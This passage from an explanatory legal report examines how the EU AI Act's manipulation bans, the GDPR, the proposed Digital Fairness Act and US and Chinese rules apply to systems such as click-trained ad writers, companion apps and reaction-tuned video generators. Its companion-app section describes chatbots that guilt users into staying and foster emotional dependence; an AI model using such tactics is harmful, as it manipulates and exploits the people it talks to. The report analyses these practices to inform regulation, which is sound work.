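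Authorities have been able to fine companies for violating the bans since August 2, 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission argues that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are severe. No authority appears to have announced a fine under either manipulation ban.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would delay many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The package would not change the wording of the manipulation bans. It would move supervision of some systems, including AI built into very large online platforms, from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office, so a single regulator would handle cases about the largest feeds.

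### Four systems put to the test

The table estimates how Article 5(1)(a) applies to four kinds of system. There is no known ruling on any of them.

| System | AI system? | Prohibited technique? | Decisions materially distorted? | Significant harm likely? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad writer trained on clicks | Yes | Usually not | Probably not | Rarely | Usually not |
| Companion app that discourages leaving | Yes | Probably | Uncertain | For some users | Only in serious cases |
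| Video generator steered by a headset | Yes | If it hides how it works | Untested | Depends on its aim | Depends on its aim |
| Slot machine without AI | No | Some features might qualify | For some players | For some players | No |

Meta's AdLlama learned from clicks how to word ads. Readers can see every word of these ads, and advertising is not manipulation in itself. Click data might teach a model to write misleading lines, which could count as a prohibited technique even if nobody intended it. But AdLlama's effect on clicks was small, and clicking on an ad for a stroller rarely harms anyone. Article 5(1)(b) might apply, however, if the same model advertised high-interest loans and the delivery system learned to show those ads in poor neighborhoods.

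Suppose a companion app's chatbot answers every goodbye by claiming to need the user. This exploits guilt and probably counts as a manipulative technique. The ban can apply even though the user sees the message, because it also covers techniques people notice but cannot resist. It would be difficult to show a serious effect, however, because the most effective reply in the farewell experiment kept people talking for little more than a minute longer than a neutral one.

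The stronger argument is that such replies make people dependent over months. The European Commission describes a companion app that fosters emotional dependence and addiction-like behavior, potentially leading to suicide. It also describes a lawful companion app that uses emotional features to be more engaging without causing unhealthy attachment. Most apps probably fall between the two. The argument is easier to make if the user is 13, because Article 5(1)(b) then applies and harm that might be acceptable for adults can be unacceptable for children.

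Suppose a virtual-reality app generates films and uses a viewer's pulse and facial expressions to keep her watching. If she knows this and chose the app because she likes being frightened, it is probably persuasion. If the app hides it, the technique could be subliminal in the Commission's broad sense, since she sees the film but not how it influences her. An authority would then have to show that the film seriously impaired a decision. Existing experiments with bodily signals provide little evidence for such a case because they have measured chills, ratings and brain activity, not harmful decisions. A case would be easier to bring if the headset offered its wearer a loan when it detected signs of distress, because the decision and the financial harm would both be clear.

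**The slot machine.** The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. A conventional slot machine only follows fixed rules, so the ban does not cover it, whatever its effect on players. They depend on national gambling rules instead. If the ban did cover it, the slot machine might be the easiest of the four to prosecute, because winning sounds after a net loss arguably mislead people about money, and people with gambling problems can account for much of what players lose. The ban could apply if a casino added a model that chose sounds and near misses for each player.

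### Objections to the ban

The most obvious objection is that the law is vague. The European Commission acknowledges that the Act does not define subliminal techniques, purposefully manipulative techniques, deceptive techniques, vulnerabilities or significant harm. The guidelines help, but a company cannot rely on them in court, and their examples often leave open the question a developer needs answered. For instance, a chatbot that fosters dependence is illegal if it causes significant harm, but the example does not specify how much dependence is too much.

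In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticized the draft's harm requirement because harm can accumulate without any single event serious enough to cross a legal threshold. Recital 29 of the final text partly addresses this problem by mentioning harm that accumulates over time, but it does not help when each person's total harm remains small.

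Harm is also hard to prove. Suppose that each year 2 in every 1,000 adults who don't use a companion app develop severe emotional dependence, compared with 3 in every 1,000 who do. By the rule of thumb used for A/B tests, detecting that difference would take about 40,000 people in each group, followed for a year. The three-week trial of flattering chatbots had 1,364 participants in all. A large company could run a trial of the size needed, but if it measured only return visits, it would not show whether users had become dependent. The law requires only that harm be reasonably likely, so an authority could rely on weaker evidence, but the company would surely challenge it.

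The best defense of the high threshold is that a broader ban would cover ordinary advertising. A charity that shows a photograph of one hungry child instead of a table of statistics exploits a well-known bias in how people give. Without the harm requirement, an AI tool that chose the photograph might be illegal, with a fine of up to 7 percent of revenue. It makes sense to reserve such a penalty for serious harm if other laws deal with lesser manipulation. The undefined terms are still a flaw, because lawmakers could have kept the threshold and explained what counts as manipulative.

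### Emotion recognition and data from the body

The AI Act is stricter about reading emotions in places where people cannot easily refuse. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and it requires no proof of harm. A call center may use voice analysis to track its customers' anger but not its employees'. A school could not use an app that detects boredom in pupils' faces and adjusts its videos to hold their attention.

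Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. Providers must meet requirements, including ones on data quality and human oversight, and people must be told that a system is reading their emotions. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements to as late as December 2027.

The rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that use biometric data, which the European Commission interprets to include heartbeats and EEG. Biometric data includes the way someone types but not what she writes, so a chatbot that infers sadness from the text of her messages is outside these rules. A system designed only to raise a viewer's pulse doesn't need to distinguish excitement from fear, so its developer could argue that it doesn't infer emotions and is also outside the rules.

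The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data whether or not a system infers emotions. A company needs a legal basis to record someone's pulse, and usually explicit consent if the data concern health or sex life. A company whose generator is tuned to sexual arousal would almost certainly need explicit consent. The requirement is less certain for EEG recorded to choose music, because the GDPR specially protects biometric data only when a company uses them to identify someone.

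Data protection cases can be easier to win than manipulation cases. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly because it lacked a legal basis for using people's data and did not check their ages. The authority did not have to show that Replika had manipulated anyone. But the GDPR protects people less once they agree to share their data. Someone who gives informed consent to a heart-rate sensor can still be exploited by the content.

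### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law can deal with manipulation that causes no significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead consumers into decisions they would not otherwise make, with or without AI. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive bans subliminal advertising in broadcasts and video services regardless of harm, so a company that flashed "eat popcorn" during a film on one of these services would break the rule even if nobody bought popcorn. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) notes that the AI Act's ban supports that directive's aims.

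On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with the Digital Fairness Act. As of early December, this is still a proposal. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the law would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Even if Parliament and the governments agreed within a year, which would be quick, the law would not apply until about the end of 2028.

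Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Unlike the Digital Services Act's rule on dark patterns, it would cover every business with an online interface, not just platforms. The proposal would also list designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could extend the list without new legislation. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the list includes false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide revenue.

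Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that, under the proposal, continuing to use a service would count as a consumer decision. A companion app that manipulated someone into staying could therefore break the law even if the person spent no money. Under the proposal's definition, vulnerability could also result from personal circumstances, not only from age or disability. Severe loneliness might therefore qualify, although it does not under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act.

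The proposal also addresses addictive design. It and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use that term in their binding provisions. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, consider this a potentially significant change. According to Stanciuc, adults would be able to switch off features that companies intend to encourage compulsive use, or can reasonably expect to have that effect. Paid loot boxes, which give players random items in a game, would be illegal for minors, and players of any age could disable them.

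Some digital rights advocates think this still asks too much of users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes this criticism in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, drawing on her work for the advocacy group EDRi. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had called for stronger rules, with the law presuming that addictive design is unfair if it uses emotional profiling or removes cues to stop, and with features that encourage people to spend time or money off by default.

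An off switch could still help. In the experiment on digital addiction, optional limits reduced people's use of apps, though the researchers had presented the limits to them directly. A switch buried in a settings menu would probably help less. Ströbele Romero (2026) warns in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that one of the proposed rules could end up like cookie banners, which people click away without reading.

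It is also unclear what the switch would do in a product with a reaction-tuned generator. Autoplay is a separate feature that a company can turn off, but if reinforcement learning has shaped every video a model makes, the company might have to offer a second model without that training. The ban on manipulative interfaces may not help either, because a manipulative video can appear in a fair interface. Authorities might have to rely on the general rules against misleading and aggressive practices.

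The proposal's rules on advertising have a similar gap. They would ban ads based on profiling when a company knows with reasonable certainty that the viewer is a minor, or when the profiling uses specially protected data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a wider ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the article on targeted advertising. These rules might therefore not cover an ad system that used clicks to learn when someone was most easily persuaded.

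### Neural data laws and China's rules on humanlike AI

Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024 to protect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the brain or other nerves. Californians can limit how companies use such data, but the law excludes information inferred from other kinds of measurement. It clearly covers EEG but probably not pulse. Skin conductance is harder to classify, because nerves control the sweat glands but a sensor on the finger measures sweat. Colorado requires consent, but only for neural data that a company uses or intends to use to identify someone. Its law might not cover data from a headband that tunes music to its wearer's brain waves without identifying her.

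These state laws regulate what companies collect, not how they influence people's behavior. China has taken a more direct approach to companion apps. The first draft of its rules on humanlike AI, published in December 2025, would prohibit developers from making addiction or psychological control a design goal. Apps would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would also have to provide an easy exit and not obstruct users who wanted to leave.

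An inspector could check the rule on leaving by saying goodbye to the chatbot and seeing whether it tries to keep her in the conversation. Under the EU's ban, she would also have to show that the chatbot's reply was likely to cause significant harm.
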